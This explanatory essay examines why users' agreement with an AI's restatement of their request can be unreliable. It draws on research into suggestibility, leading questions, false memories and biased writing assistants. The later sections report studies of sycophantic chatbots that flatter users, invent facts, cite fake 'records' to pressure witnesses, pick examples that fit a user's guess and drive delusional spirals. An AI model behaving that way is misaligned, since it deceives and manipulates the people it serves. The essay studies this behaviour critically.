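The forensic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson, who studied false confessions, distinguished suggestibility from compliance. A suggestible person comes to believe what a questioner suggests, while a compliant person goes along without believing it, perhaps to please the questioner or to end the interview.

Suppose an assistant says "You want the report to cover last year" when the user meant the last three years. A suggestible user starts to think that one year was the plan. A compliant user still wants three years but doesn't object. Both say yes. If the assistant later makes it easier to disagree, the compliant user may speak up, but the suggestible user will still confirm the misreading, because they now believe it.

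Both suggestibility and compliance seem to happen with AI. In Wu's study, the participants who defended the swapped response as their own choice look suggestible. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the participants who noticed a fault but left it alone look more compliant than suggestible, although they had no interviewer to please.

### Mental load, time pressure and anxiety

Mental load makes false agreement more likely, but only slightly in Hu and colleagues' experiments with a foreign language.

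Comparing telephone and face-to-face surveys gives indirect evidence on whether people say yes because of mental load or out of politeness. If people agreed mainly to please the interviewer in front of them, they should agree more often face to face than by phone. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* cites two research groups that found more agreement by phone and a third that found no difference. Agreement may be higher by phone because phone interviews are harder to follow or because people pay less attention to them.

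People who score lower on tests of cognitive ability agree more often with personality statements regardless of content, according to research cited in *Can you tell people's cognitive ability level from their response patterns*. They also contradict themselves more and answer "don't know" more often. In signal detection theory, a habit of agreeing lowers the threshold for saying yes, while haphazard answers make it harder to tell right readings from wrong ones, a problem that remains if an assistant corrects only for the habit of agreeing.

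Time pressure should have a similar effect to mental load if it makes users check less. Anxiety could make users more or less careful. Someone afraid of a serious mistake may read a restatement twice, while someone who wants an unpleasant exchange to end may say yes at once. In a police interview, the effects of stress and deference are hard to separate because the interviewer both causes the anxiety and has power over the person answering. A user rebooking a flight an hour before departure is also under pressure, but has nobody to defer to.

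### Deference to the person asking

Sigelman and colleagues interviewed children and adults with intellectual disabilities and counted how many questions each person answered appropriately. People did best with yes/no questions and with choices between pictures. They found either-or questions harder, and spoken multiple-choice and open-ended questions hardest.

Researchers have reported yes-saying among people with intellectual disabilities, which Pilnick, Clegg and colleagues (2010), in *Questioning the answer*, sum up as "if in doubt, say yes". *Outcome Measures in intellectual disability* lists memory as one difficulty, since a person may forget the question while deciding how to answer it. Adults with intellectual disabilities may also feel they have to match what an authority figure seems to expect, according to *Narrative Practice in Investigative Interviews of Individuals With Intellectual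 Disability*.

*Outcome Measures in intellectual disability* also describes people in this group who say no to every question and others who pick whichever option came last.

The questioner can cause the problem too. Pilnick and colleagues describe an interview, recorded by the psychologist Mark Rapley, in which a woman called Anne answers a survey question with a clear "no". The form allows only "never", "sometimes" or "usually", so the interviewer asks "never?" and then "sometimes?", and Anne stands by her answer. She changes it only when the interviewer adds "or usually". She may have given in, or she may have worked out that the interviewer wanted a different kind of answer.

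Any user who rejects a plan may eventually approve it if the assistant keeps proposing it, because no other answer seems to work. A yes that follows several nos is therefore weaker evidence that the assistant understood than a yes given straight away.

The linguist Diana Eades has studied a similar pattern among Aboriginal people in Australian police interviews and courts. In *Judicial understandings of Aboriginality and language use* (2016), she defines gratuitous concurrence as saying yes to a question whether or not the speaker agrees with it or even understands it. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Common difficulties facing Aboriginal witnesses* describes it as a way to placate the questioner. Eades treats it as part of how many Aboriginal people use English, and stresses that it can occur in someone whose grammar and vocabulary are close to general Australian English, so even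 a fluent speaker's yes may not mean agreement.

In many Western interviews, people take a pause of more than about a second to mean that the speaker has nothing to say or is inventing an answer. Eades writes that silence is a positive and productive part of much Aboriginal conversation. A voice assistant that treats a short silence as permission to continue could cut off someone who is still thinking.

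These findings come largely from encounters with police and lawyers, who can do a person serious harm. People who agree with them may feel much freer to contradict a chatbot. Patients may also agree with a doctor because they fear seeming difficult to someone whose help they will need again, but few users depend on an assistant's goodwill in that way.

### Second-language speakers

Someone working in a second language may face extra mental load, partial understanding and unfamiliar habits of conversation all at once. Cooke's *Indigenous interpreting issues for courts* reports that some police, lawyers and judges think Aboriginal people seldom need interpreters because most can answer simple questions in English. Some lawyers even see interpreters as an obstacle because they make witnesses harder to lead in cross-examination.

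A person who can answer a simple question may not follow a complicated one. For example, an assistant might reply to a user who writes adequate English with a polished restatement of the request, saying it will "consolidate the redundant entries". The user recognises "entries", assumes the rest is a formal version of the request and says yes, without realising that the assistant plans to delete anything.

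Unlike a courtroom, a language model can restate the request in the user's first language without an interpreter. That wouldn't remove a habit of deference, but it would help with vocabulary and mental load.

### Do people defer to machines?

People tend to give a kinder answer to someone who asks "how did I do?" than to a third party who asks about that person. Nass, Moon and Carney tested whether people do the same with computers. Thirty people did a task on a text-based computer and then assessed its performance, either on the same computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave kinder assessments. Reeves and Nass (1996) concluded that people are polite to computers, too.

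The result supports the idea that people apply social rules to computers even when they know no person is there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains this idea, which is known as "computers are social actors". If the result holds for chatbots, an assistant that asks "Did I understand you?" will get a more flattering answer than a separate form would. But the experiment was small and measured ratings of performance, so it doesn't show that people approve a computer's misreadings to be polite.

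People may also be less polite to computers than to each other. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people deferred more to an interviewer, and tried harder to engage or appease it, when it was labelled human rather than computer. *Media Inequality in Conversation*, by Shechtman and Horowitz, also disputes that people treat humans and computers alike. *It's only a computer* (2014) argues that people worry less about the impression they make on a virtual interviewer. If people are less polite to computers, users should find it easier to tell an AI that it has misunderstood than to tell a person.

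Evidence about politeness to chatbots is mostly indirect. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that users said "please" and "thank you" more than the models did, though they tended not to start that way. The researchers suggest that people begin as if using a search engine and later adopt the manners of human conversation. But a user can say "thanks" and still correct a mistake.

An assistant's politeness may matter more. A review cited by *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) found that polite AI systems gained more trust and acceptance, especially in health care and education. Courtesy doesn't make an interpretation more accurate, so users could also accept more misreadings from a polite assistant.

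### Advisers that were always wrong

People may also defer to an AI because they think it knows better. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them by text message with an adviser. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

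Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Participant's view of the fifth question | Learned the correct answers along the way? | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
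| Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

When people didn't have the correct answers, an adviser that had been wrong all four times was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The first two rows come from separate experiments, but Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people to the conditions in the last two rows and found the same pattern.

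Most of these participants seem to have changed their minds rather than simply given in, which is closer to what Gudjonsson calls suggestibility than to compliance. Among unsure participants who didn't learn the answers, confidence moved about 45 points towards the adviser's answer on a scale from −100 to 100, regardless of the adviser's record.

People with the always-wrong adviser estimated that it had made more errors than people with the always-right one did (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed it just as often. Even among people who had seen the correct answers and rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, 61% sided with it on a question they were unsure about.

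People who were less confident in their own answer were somewhat more likely to say yes regardless of whether a claim was true. Jones and colleagues used a statistical model of conversations in which the adviser's record couldn't account for the difference between true and false claims. They estimated that people who started out 50% confident accepted 83% of true claims and 82% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.0. People who started out 90% confident accepted 77% of true claims and 60% of false ones, a ratio of 1.3.

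People who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade in those subjects. People who enjoy effortful thinking were only slightly harder to persuade. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a scale of that enjoyment lowered the adviser's success rate by about 4 percentage points. An assistant would therefore learn little from a user's job title about how reliable their yes is.

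In an experiment that compared GPT-5 with human advisers, when the adviser disagreed with participants in the first conversation, 83% sided with the model and only 50% with a human. Mistaking the model for a person doesn't explain this deference, because 94% of those who had talked to it correctly identified it as an AI afterwards. Participants were also better at telling true claims from false ones when a human made them. In the final conversation, they accepted 65% of the humans' true claims and 33% of their false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5.

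The experiments probably raised these rates by paying participants nothing for correct answers and instructing the models to be as persuasive as possible. By contrast, an assistant that has misread a request usually states its reading without arguing for it. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a one-line hint giving the adviser's answer, people who were sure of their own answer and got no feedback switched in only 16% to 19% of cases.

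The questions were also about facts, which an AI might well know better than the user. People have much better grounds for trusting themselves about what they want, so the results apply more directly when a request depends on something the user doesn't know, such as which database setting will keep old records. In that case, the user may mistake the assistant's guess for their own intention and never learn that the guess was wrong.

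### What an average acceptance rate hides

As an invented example, suppose an assistant reads 80% of requests correctly and its users approve 95% of correct readings. Nine in ten users approve 30% of wrong readings, and the rest approve 90%. The average false acceptance rate is then 36%, so across all users a yes has a likelihood ratio of 2.6 and raises confidence that the reading is correct from 80% to 91%.

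| | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Confidence after a yes | Share of restatements approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tenths of users | 3.2 | 93% | 82% |
| The other tenth | 1.06 | 81% | 94% |

A yes from the smaller group is almost no evidence that the assistant understood. If the assistant uses the average, it will estimate that 9% of the readings this group approves are wrong, when the true figure is 19%.

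The assistant may also misread these users more often, for example because they are writing in a second language. If it read only 60% of their requests correctly, they would still approve 93% of its restatements, and a yes would raise confidence that it had read a request correctly to just 61%. A company that counted rejections to find problems would therefore find the fewest among the users it served worst.

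Researchers who plant errors to measure the false acceptance rate can still miss the users most likely to say yes regardless. If they recruit only fluent, confident participants, the rate they measure won't apply to everyone else.

### Is it fair to discount some people's yes?

Giving less weight to a yes from anyone in the smaller group could be disrespectful and discriminatory, even if the arithmetic seems to support it. A user with a disability might have to confirm a plan three times when everyone else confirms it once, or see the assistant ask a carer for the real answer. Pilnick and colleagues note that recent thinking about people with intellectual disabilities presents self-determination as a right, which a person hardly has if others don't accept their answers.

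Group patterns are also a poor guide to individuals. In a US survey of 11,391 adults who use services for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, interviewers judged that 62% understood the questions and answered consistently. An assistant that discounted every yes from this group would misjudge most of its members.

In *Stack v WA*, a trial judge in Perth stopped lawyers from asking a young Aboriginal witness leading questions, whose wording suggests the answer, and told the jury about gratuitous concurrence, the tendency to say yes whether or not one agrees or understands. The appeal court overturned the conviction by two to one because of that ban. The judges noted that the witness lived in a suburb, had been to a mainstream school and spoke no Aboriginal language. Eades replies that none of this settles how a person has learned to converse, and that it would have helped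 to ask who he spent his time with growing up. Two of the judges also cited passages in which he had disagreed with the lawyer's suggestions, sometimes vigorously, which is more direct evidence than his background.

Ignoring the pattern can also do harm. In *R v Kina*, a Queensland appeal court found that an Aboriginal woman's lawyers had never learned her story, so a jury convicted her of murder without hearing her defence. The court blamed "cultural, psychological and personal factors" that made communication exceptionally difficult, and noted that none of the lawyers had training in communicating with Aboriginal people.

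A better response to unreliable yeses is to change the question. Dean Mildren, a former judge in Australia's Northern Territory, disallowed leading questions when he thought a witness was too suggestible for them to be fair. This requires the lawyer to ask differently and doesn't discredit the witness. Mildren still had to decide which witnesses needed this protection, and that decision went wrong on appeal in *Stack*. An assistant can avoid that decision by using the improved check with everyone, so no user has to prove their yes is sincere or disclose a disability to get a fair question.

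Replacing every yes/no question with an open one would not suit the people the new check is meant to protect, because Sigelman and colleagues' interviewees found open questions hardest. The interviewees did about as well with pictures as with yes/no questions, so an assistant might show two versions of the tidied folder and ask which one the user wants.

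## How does the wording of a check shape the answer?

A user can say yes to one wording of a question and no to another, even though the AI's reading of the request is the same. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, describe a leading question as one that "by its form or content, suggests to the witness what answer is desired".

*SparkMe* (2026), which presents an AI interviewer, uses a stricter definition of a leading question to grade the interviewer. A question is leading if it introduces new content, takes something for granted or evaluates the person's answer. By that standard, nearly every useful restatement is leading, because it has to include the AI's guess about what the user left out. Whether the user can see the guess and easily reject it matters more than whether the restatement is leading.

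### Wording that pushes towards yes

An AI that asks "Should I delete the old files today or tomorrow?" has assumed that the user wants them deleted. A user who wanted them archived can't answer with either day and has to object to the question. Callers to Bohus's room-booking system left about half of the wrong values uncorrected when the system built them into its next question.

A tag such as "right?" or a rising tone turns a statement into a question that expects a yes. In a consultation analysed in *Agenda Setting in Outpatient Consultation of Older Adults With Long‐COVID*, a doctor opens with "Everything's good?" and the patient answers "I wish". When the doctor asks why, the patient says only that she is not comfortable, and the doctor has to guess what she means. She managed to disagree, but the opening question didn't help her explain what was wrong.

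Offering a single option has a similar effect. Someone who hears "Shall I delete everything older than a year?" may say yes because it sounds reasonable and no alternative comes to mind. In Conrad and colleagues' interviews, people agreed with an unlikely interpretation about twice as often as others came up with it themselves.

With a preselected default, the user doesn't have to say yes. If the box beside "delete permanently" is already ticked, a user who clicks "continue" may have chosen deletion or may never have looked at the box, and the software records the same thing either way.

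Vague and flattering restatements are hard to reject because they contain so little to disagree with. "You want a well-organised folder your team can rely on" is true of almost anyone who asks for a tidy folder. An assistant could write that sentence whichever files it planned to delete, so the user would be about as likely to say yes whether or not it had understood, which means a likelihood ratio of about 1.

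### One confirmation written four ways

Suppose the assistant with the shared folder has decided to delete every file that nobody has opened for a year. It could check with the user in any of these ways:

| What the assistant writes | What the reply would reveal |
|---|---|
| "I'll give your team the tidy folder it deserves. Sound good?" | A yes shows only that the user still wants the job done. |
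| "You want the old files gone, right?" | A yes shows that the user wants some files out of the folder, but not which ones, or whether "gone" means deleted or archived. |
| "I would permanently delete the 212 files nobody has opened for a year, including nine signed contracts. Is that what you want?" | A yes from someone who read the question is good evidence that the rule is right. A bare no leaves open what is wrong with it. |
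| "Which files should go, and what should happen to them?" | The answer gives the user's own rule, or shows that they don't have one yet. |

The version with the contracts is leading by *SparkMe*'s definition, because it introduces a rule the user never mentioned. It is still far better than the vague version, since a user who meant duplicate drafts will probably notice the word "contracts". The open question introduces no rule, but it takes more effort to answer, and a reply like "the old ones" leaves the original ambiguity unresolved.

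### How one word changed what witnesses reported

Loftus and Palmer showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, or the same question with a different verb. Nine students got each verb.

Students who read that the cars "smashed" into each other gave an average estimate of 40.8 mph, while those who read that they "contacted" each other gave 31.8 mph. "Hit" produced an average of 34 mph, and "bumped" and "collided" about 38 and 39 mph. Changing the verb shifted the average by as much as 9 mph, but the real speed had little effect. Four of the films showed staged crashes at 20, 30, 40 and 40 mph, and the average estimates for all four were between 36 and 40 mph. The students couldn't judge the speed well, which made it easier for the wording to influence them.

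Loftus and Palmer saw two possible explanations. A student torn between 30 and 40 mph might have chosen based on the verb, or the verb might have changed how the student remembered the crash. To find out, they showed 150 other students a film of an accident. They asked a third of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another third the same question with "hit", and asked the rest nothing about speed. A week later, they asked everyone, "Did you see any broken glass?" The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group not asked about speed.

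Loftus and Palmer thought the verb had become part of the memory. The students may instead have remembered only that the cars smashed, and inferred that there was probably glass. Either way, the questioner's verb affected answers to a different question a week later. But two thirds of the "smashed" group still said no, and the ordinary word "hit" had almost no effect.

Even changing "a" to "the" can affect the answer. In an experiment by Loftus and Zanni, described in Loftus (1975), 100 students watched a film of a car accident and then answered 22 questions, including three about things that weren't in the film. Half the students got questions such as "Did you see a broken headlight?" and the other half "Did you see the broken headlight?" People normally say "the" only when they assume the thing exists. When the item was missing from the film, 15% of answers to the "the" questions were yes,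 against 7% for "a". The "the" questions also drew fewer "I don't know" answers. An assistant that asks "Should I remove the outdated version?" may therefore discourage the user from admitting they don't know, which would have given it a good reason to slow down.

Davis and Schiffman, in *The influence of the wording of interrogatives*, found a related effect outside the laboratory. After a sudden disability forced an instructor to stop teaching after two weeks, the replacement asked the students what the instructor had looked like. Some questions falsely implied that the instructor had a feature, as asking about "his moustache" would if he had none. Students gave more wrong answers to these than to questions that used "a", as in "a moustache". They also gave more uncertain answers, the opposite of what Loftus and Zanni found, so an assumption in a question can apparently make people hesitate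 as well as agree.

A question may change what a person remembers even if they don't say yes to it. In another experiment, Loftus asked people who had seen a film shot from a moving car whether they had seen the children getting on the school bus. The film showed no bus, but a week later these people were more likely to remember seeing one than people who hadn't been asked the question.

### "Something else" and "anything else"

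Patients often see a doctor about more than one problem but mention only one. Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, had 20 American family doctors see four patients each as usual. They then randomly assigned each doctor one of two questions to ask once later patients had explained their main problem:

- "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?"
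- "Is there something else you want to address in the visit today?"

The 224 patients had listed their concerns in a survey before the visit, so the researchers could see which ones never came up. Asking about "something else" eliminated 78% of these unmet concerns compared with the usual visits. Asking about "anything else" had no effect distinguishable from chance. According to *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary from the US agency that funded the study, 90% of patients with more than one concern said yes to "something", and 53% said yes to "anything".

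Leydon, Stuart and colleagues point out in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns* that people say "I have some pain" but "I don't have any pain", so "some" fits more naturally with a yes and "any" with a no.

Asking about "something else" therefore mildly leads patients towards yes, which was useful here. Patients did not raise more concerns that were missing from their lists, and visits did not get longer, so the wording seems to have produced more true yeses without many false ones. An assistant could similarly ask "Is there something I've left out?", so that a user who tends to say yes is invited to correct its reading instead of approving it.

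That may work less well for an assistant than it did for the doctors. The patients already knew what was bothering them and had just written it down, whereas a user first has to notice what the assistant left out. The finding also didn't carry over to Britain, where Leydon and colleagues tried both wordings in a trial with 320 patients and saw no visible difference in how many concerns came up. But there was little to improve, since only nine of the 252 patients with complete answers left without raising everything they had planned to, and in about half of the consultations recorded without either question, patients brought up further concerns or a list unprompted. Leydon and colleagues suggest that asking early may matter more than the exact word.

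### A chatbot that questioned witnesses

An AI that asks a leading question can also comment on the answer. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects people's memories. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and split them into four groups of 50.

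One group answered no questions before the memory test. Another filled in a survey of 25 yes/no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. A third group got the same questions from a chatbot that moved on after each answer. The last group got them from a chatbot built on GPT-4, now an old model, which commented on each answer.

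If a participant said yes to the camera question, this chatbot replied that the answer was correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail. Afterwards, everyone rated on a seven-point scale whether they had seen each of the five false details. Chan and colleagues counted any rating on the yes side as a false memory.

| Group | False memories soon afterwards | False memories a week later |
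|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot without comments | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Each figure is the average share of the five details for that group. The difference between the survey and the chatbot without comments could easily be due to chance, so putting the questions in a chat window did little by itself. Adding the comments raised the rate by about 10 percentage points. People in the group with comments were also about twice as confident in their false memories as people who had answered no questions. Confidence in true memories was about the same in every group.

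The chatbot may have misled people by arguing with those who disagreed, as well as by agreeing with the others. When one participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have" and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen one. Chan and colleagues had instructed the model to treat the false details as established facts. Because the chatbot combined praise, invented details and pressure on people who objected, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the effect. The researchers had also told participants that it was a police chatbot, so some may have said yes because they believed the police had better evidence than their own memory.

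The group that answered no questions never saw the misleading survey, yet its false memories nearly doubled within a week. Chan and colleagues suspect that people mixed up what they had seen with what they had later heard or imagined. The memory test included questions about things like the tattoo, so it may have caused some of these false memories.

A summary can also create false memories, even though it asks no questions. In an experiment with 180 people reported in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), people who had read an article formed more false memories of it after a misleading summary, and more still after discussing it with a misleading chatbot. An AI's restatement of a request is also a summary, and a user who reads an inaccurate one may later remember it as what they asked for. Unlike Chan's witnesses, who couldn't go back to the video,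 the user can scroll up and check their own words.

### When the restatement replaces the wish

People also restate each other's wishes inaccurately. In a British trial of a new way to care for patients with several long-term conditions, nurses asked patients which health problems mattered most to them and printed the answers as an agenda for the doctor. According to *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result*, nurses asked the question in 99% of cases, but researchers often saw them reword the answers in more medical terms, and the doctor then worked from the nurse's version.

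A patient may still notice that the printed concern isn't quite theirs, but a mismatch is harder to notice when someone else's wording arrives before you have worked out what you think. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied people writing about whether social media is good for society. An AI, set up to favour one side, suggested how to continue whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. The researchers replayed the sessions to 19 of the writers and asked what they had been thinking. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions.

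The writers often stopped to judge a suggestion before they had finished their own thought. If they agreed with it, they built on it. Topics from the suggestions turned up in the finished essays even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for text that the writers had accepted directly. Yet the writers felt fully in control, because they could always edit the result. They had decided whether they agreed with a suggestion, which is easier than working out what they think, and agreeing with it doesn't settle what they think.

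### Did the AI find the opinion or change it?

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults form and record their own views before seeing an AI's version. For each of three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI then wrote its own version from the rating, the reasons or the paragraph. Participants could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, and then chose whether to use that version or their own paragraph to explain their view to someone.

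Participants preferred the AI's version in 63% of 4,503 cases, preferred their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. In 52% of the cases where they preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. They had edited the AI's text only 23% of the time, and most of those edits were small.

The AI may have helped people find words for what they meant. Most people aren't practised writers, but they can recognise a good statement of their view even if they couldn't have written it. These writers had also just written their own version, so they could compare the two, and choosing the AI's saved them no work.

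However, a majority of the writers preferred the AI's version even when the model was given only their rating of the proposal. A rating of 80 out of 100 doesn't include the person's reasons, so the model had to supply them. The writers may have recognised those reasons as their own, since many people support a policy for the same few reasons. But they may also have adopted reasons they hadn't had before.

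The other reading is that the AI changed what people meant. Separate readers, who didn't know which texts involved AI, thought the AI versions came from people with more extreme views (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confidence (by 7.8 points). Most writers said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme, but warning another group that it tends to do this didn't change how often they edited the text or how often they preferred it.

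None of this shows that anyone's opinion changed, because people can also approve a well-written paragraph that misstates their view. Two results from Röttger and colleagues suggest this. Readers' impressions of the writers matched the writers' own reports less closely when the text was AI-assisted. And when the researchers selected AI paragraphs whose stance was closer to the writer's own, people preferred them to their own text less often (49% of the time, down from 59%). If people had liked the AI's text mainly because it was faithful, that share should have risen. The selected paragraphs also came across as less clear and less confident, though, so the drop may just reflect weaker writing.

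An experiment could separate the three possibilities. Researchers would record people's ratings, then randomly give each person a paragraph that states their view either somewhat more strongly or somewhat less strongly than they rated it, with both versions equally well written. If people recognise their own view, they should edit the paragraph back towards their original rating. If they mostly approve good prose, they should leave the paragraph alone but give the same rating again a month later. If the text changes minds, the two groups' ratings should move apart and stay apart.

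Experiments with biased writing assistants test something close to this. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes how more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant biased for or against it. Those with an assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Neither warning people beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards reduced the shift, Williams-Ceci says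 in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

These results are good evidence that AI text can change opinions. People's views depended on which assistant they got, which is hard to explain if they were only discovering views they already held. But the researchers had deliberately biased the assistants, and the suggestions arrived while people were still writing. Röttger's writers had already put their view into words, which may have partly protected them.

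Sometimes the user has no preference before the AI asks. If the user with the shared folder had never thought about the year-old files, they may decide only when the assistant proposes deleting them, and they might have agreed just as readily to a proposal to archive them.

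## How can an agreeable AI and an agreeing user reinforce a mistake?

If an assistant agrees with a user's guess and the user then agrees with the assistant, the guess can start to look like an established fact. Yet only the user had any grounds for it, and those may have been slight. The assistant's agreement is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or defer to the user at the expense of accuracy. A similar process can run over months when companies train or grade new models on people's approval and so reward models that agree.

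### One guess counted three times

Suppose the user with the shared folder remarks that the files nobody has opened for a year are probably drafts. The assistant replies, "The old files are drafts, so they can go. Shall I delete them?" The user was only guessing, but assumes the assistant has checked and says yes. The assistant then notes that the user has confirmed the old files are drafts, although neither of them has opened any of the files to check.

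Suppose the old files had a 50% chance of all being drafts, and the user's hunch that they were has a likelihood ratio of 2. The hunch raises the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, or 67%. The assistant's restatement only repeats the hunch, and the user's yes only repeats the restatement, so neither should change the odds further. Anyone who counts all three remarks as separate evidence doubles the odds three times and arrives at 8:1, or 89%.

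The yes is still good evidence of what the user wants, but not of what is in the files. Recording the user's wish separately from the guess about the files would show the assistant that it still had to open some of them.

Engineers who combine readings from several sensors have long known this mistake as double counting, according to Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. They cite a formula for reports whose errors follow bell curves of equal width and have a correlation of ρ with each other:

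number of independent reports that k reports are worth = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

Three reports with a correlation of 0.9 provide about as much evidence as 1.07 independent reports, so the second and third add almost nothing. If the user opened a few of the files before saying yes, the correlation would be lower and the yes would be real evidence about the files.

Language models can make this mistake even when no one is trying to be agreeable. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that models went from "unsure" to "true" about a claim when they were given copies of the same news report. But *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports signs that most models allow for at least some kinds of dependence between sources.

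*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on puzzles in which some reports only passed on earlier ones. The prompts labeled these repeats. After eight of them, the models' log-odds had still moved by about 1 on average, enough to take a 50% belief to 73%. Training the models to keep their answers steady when a report added nothing cut this drift by about 90%, and the models still responded to new evidence. But in ordinary conversations, repeats aren't labeled.

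Telling a model to count each source once can make its estimates worse. In some of Shao and colleagues' puzzles, repeated reports from one source had independent errors, so the repeats contained new information. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 of these puzzles, and their estimates got worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse on these puzzles, but the instruction helped it when the repeats were exact copies. Similarly, an assistant that ignored every yes after the first would miss the occasional user who had checked before saying yes again.

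### Examples chosen to fit the guess

An assistant can strengthen a wrong belief without saying anything false, and without any bias on the user's part. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who states a guess and asks for more evidence. An unbiased assistant would give examples drawn from the world as it is. A sycophantic one gives examples that would be typical if the guess were right. If the user takes these for unbiased examples, then on average:

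average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Here h is any hypothesis, d₀ is what the user knew at the start and d₁ is the assistant's example. By this formula, belief in each hypothesis is on average the same after the example as before it across many users, so users as a group get no closer to the truth. This assumes that users state each guess with a probability equal to their belief in it.

Suppose users give hypothesis A a 60% chance and hypothesis B a 40% chance, so 60% of them suggest A. A certain kind of example turns up 80% of the time if A is true and 20% of the time if B is. Users who see this kind become 86% sure of A, while the confidence of those who see the other kind falls to 27%. The sycophantic assistant shows the first kind to 56% of users, so average confidence in A stays at 60% whichever hypothesis is true. If B were true, an unbiased assistant would lower that average to 39%.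 Individual users still change their minds, and those who keep asking about the same guess become increasingly sure of it.

Batista and Griffiths tested this by asking 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 showed another sequence that fitted the rule. Someone who guessed "goes up by 2" might see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which doesn't.

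| What the chatbot showed | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever it chose without instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Among people who used another version of the chatbot, told to praise their thinking, 11.8% discovered the rule, so the choice of examples may matter more than flattery. The gap in discovery rates between the random-number group and the default-chatbot group is too large to be chance, but the gaps between the other groups are less certain. In the random-number group, 16% dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw only fitting sequences. Most people who saw random numbers never found the rule, but they came to doubt their guess.

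An assistant can make the same mistake when it checks its interpretation of a request. If it lists five old drafts it would delete and leaves out the contracts, the user will probably say yes even if the deletion rule is wrong.

### How a conversation can spiral

The Human Line Project collects reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas during long chatbot conversations. It had documented almost 300 cases when Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) published *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They asked whether this could happen to a user who reasons perfectly.

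In their simulation, the user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, the user voices support for one of the claims, choosing each with a probability equal to their confidence in it. The chatbot has two new facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true claim, and it mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user voiced, making up a fact if necessary. The user doesn't suspect this and updates by Bayes' rule. Each fact multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 1.5, so a user who has heard twelve more facts on one side than on the other is over 99% sure.

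Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Almost no users became 99% sure of the false claim with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic. The other half became sure of the truth, because the chatbot reinforced whichever opinion the user happened to express early on. A chatbot that was sycophantic in only a tenth of rounds still misled measurably more users than an impartial one.

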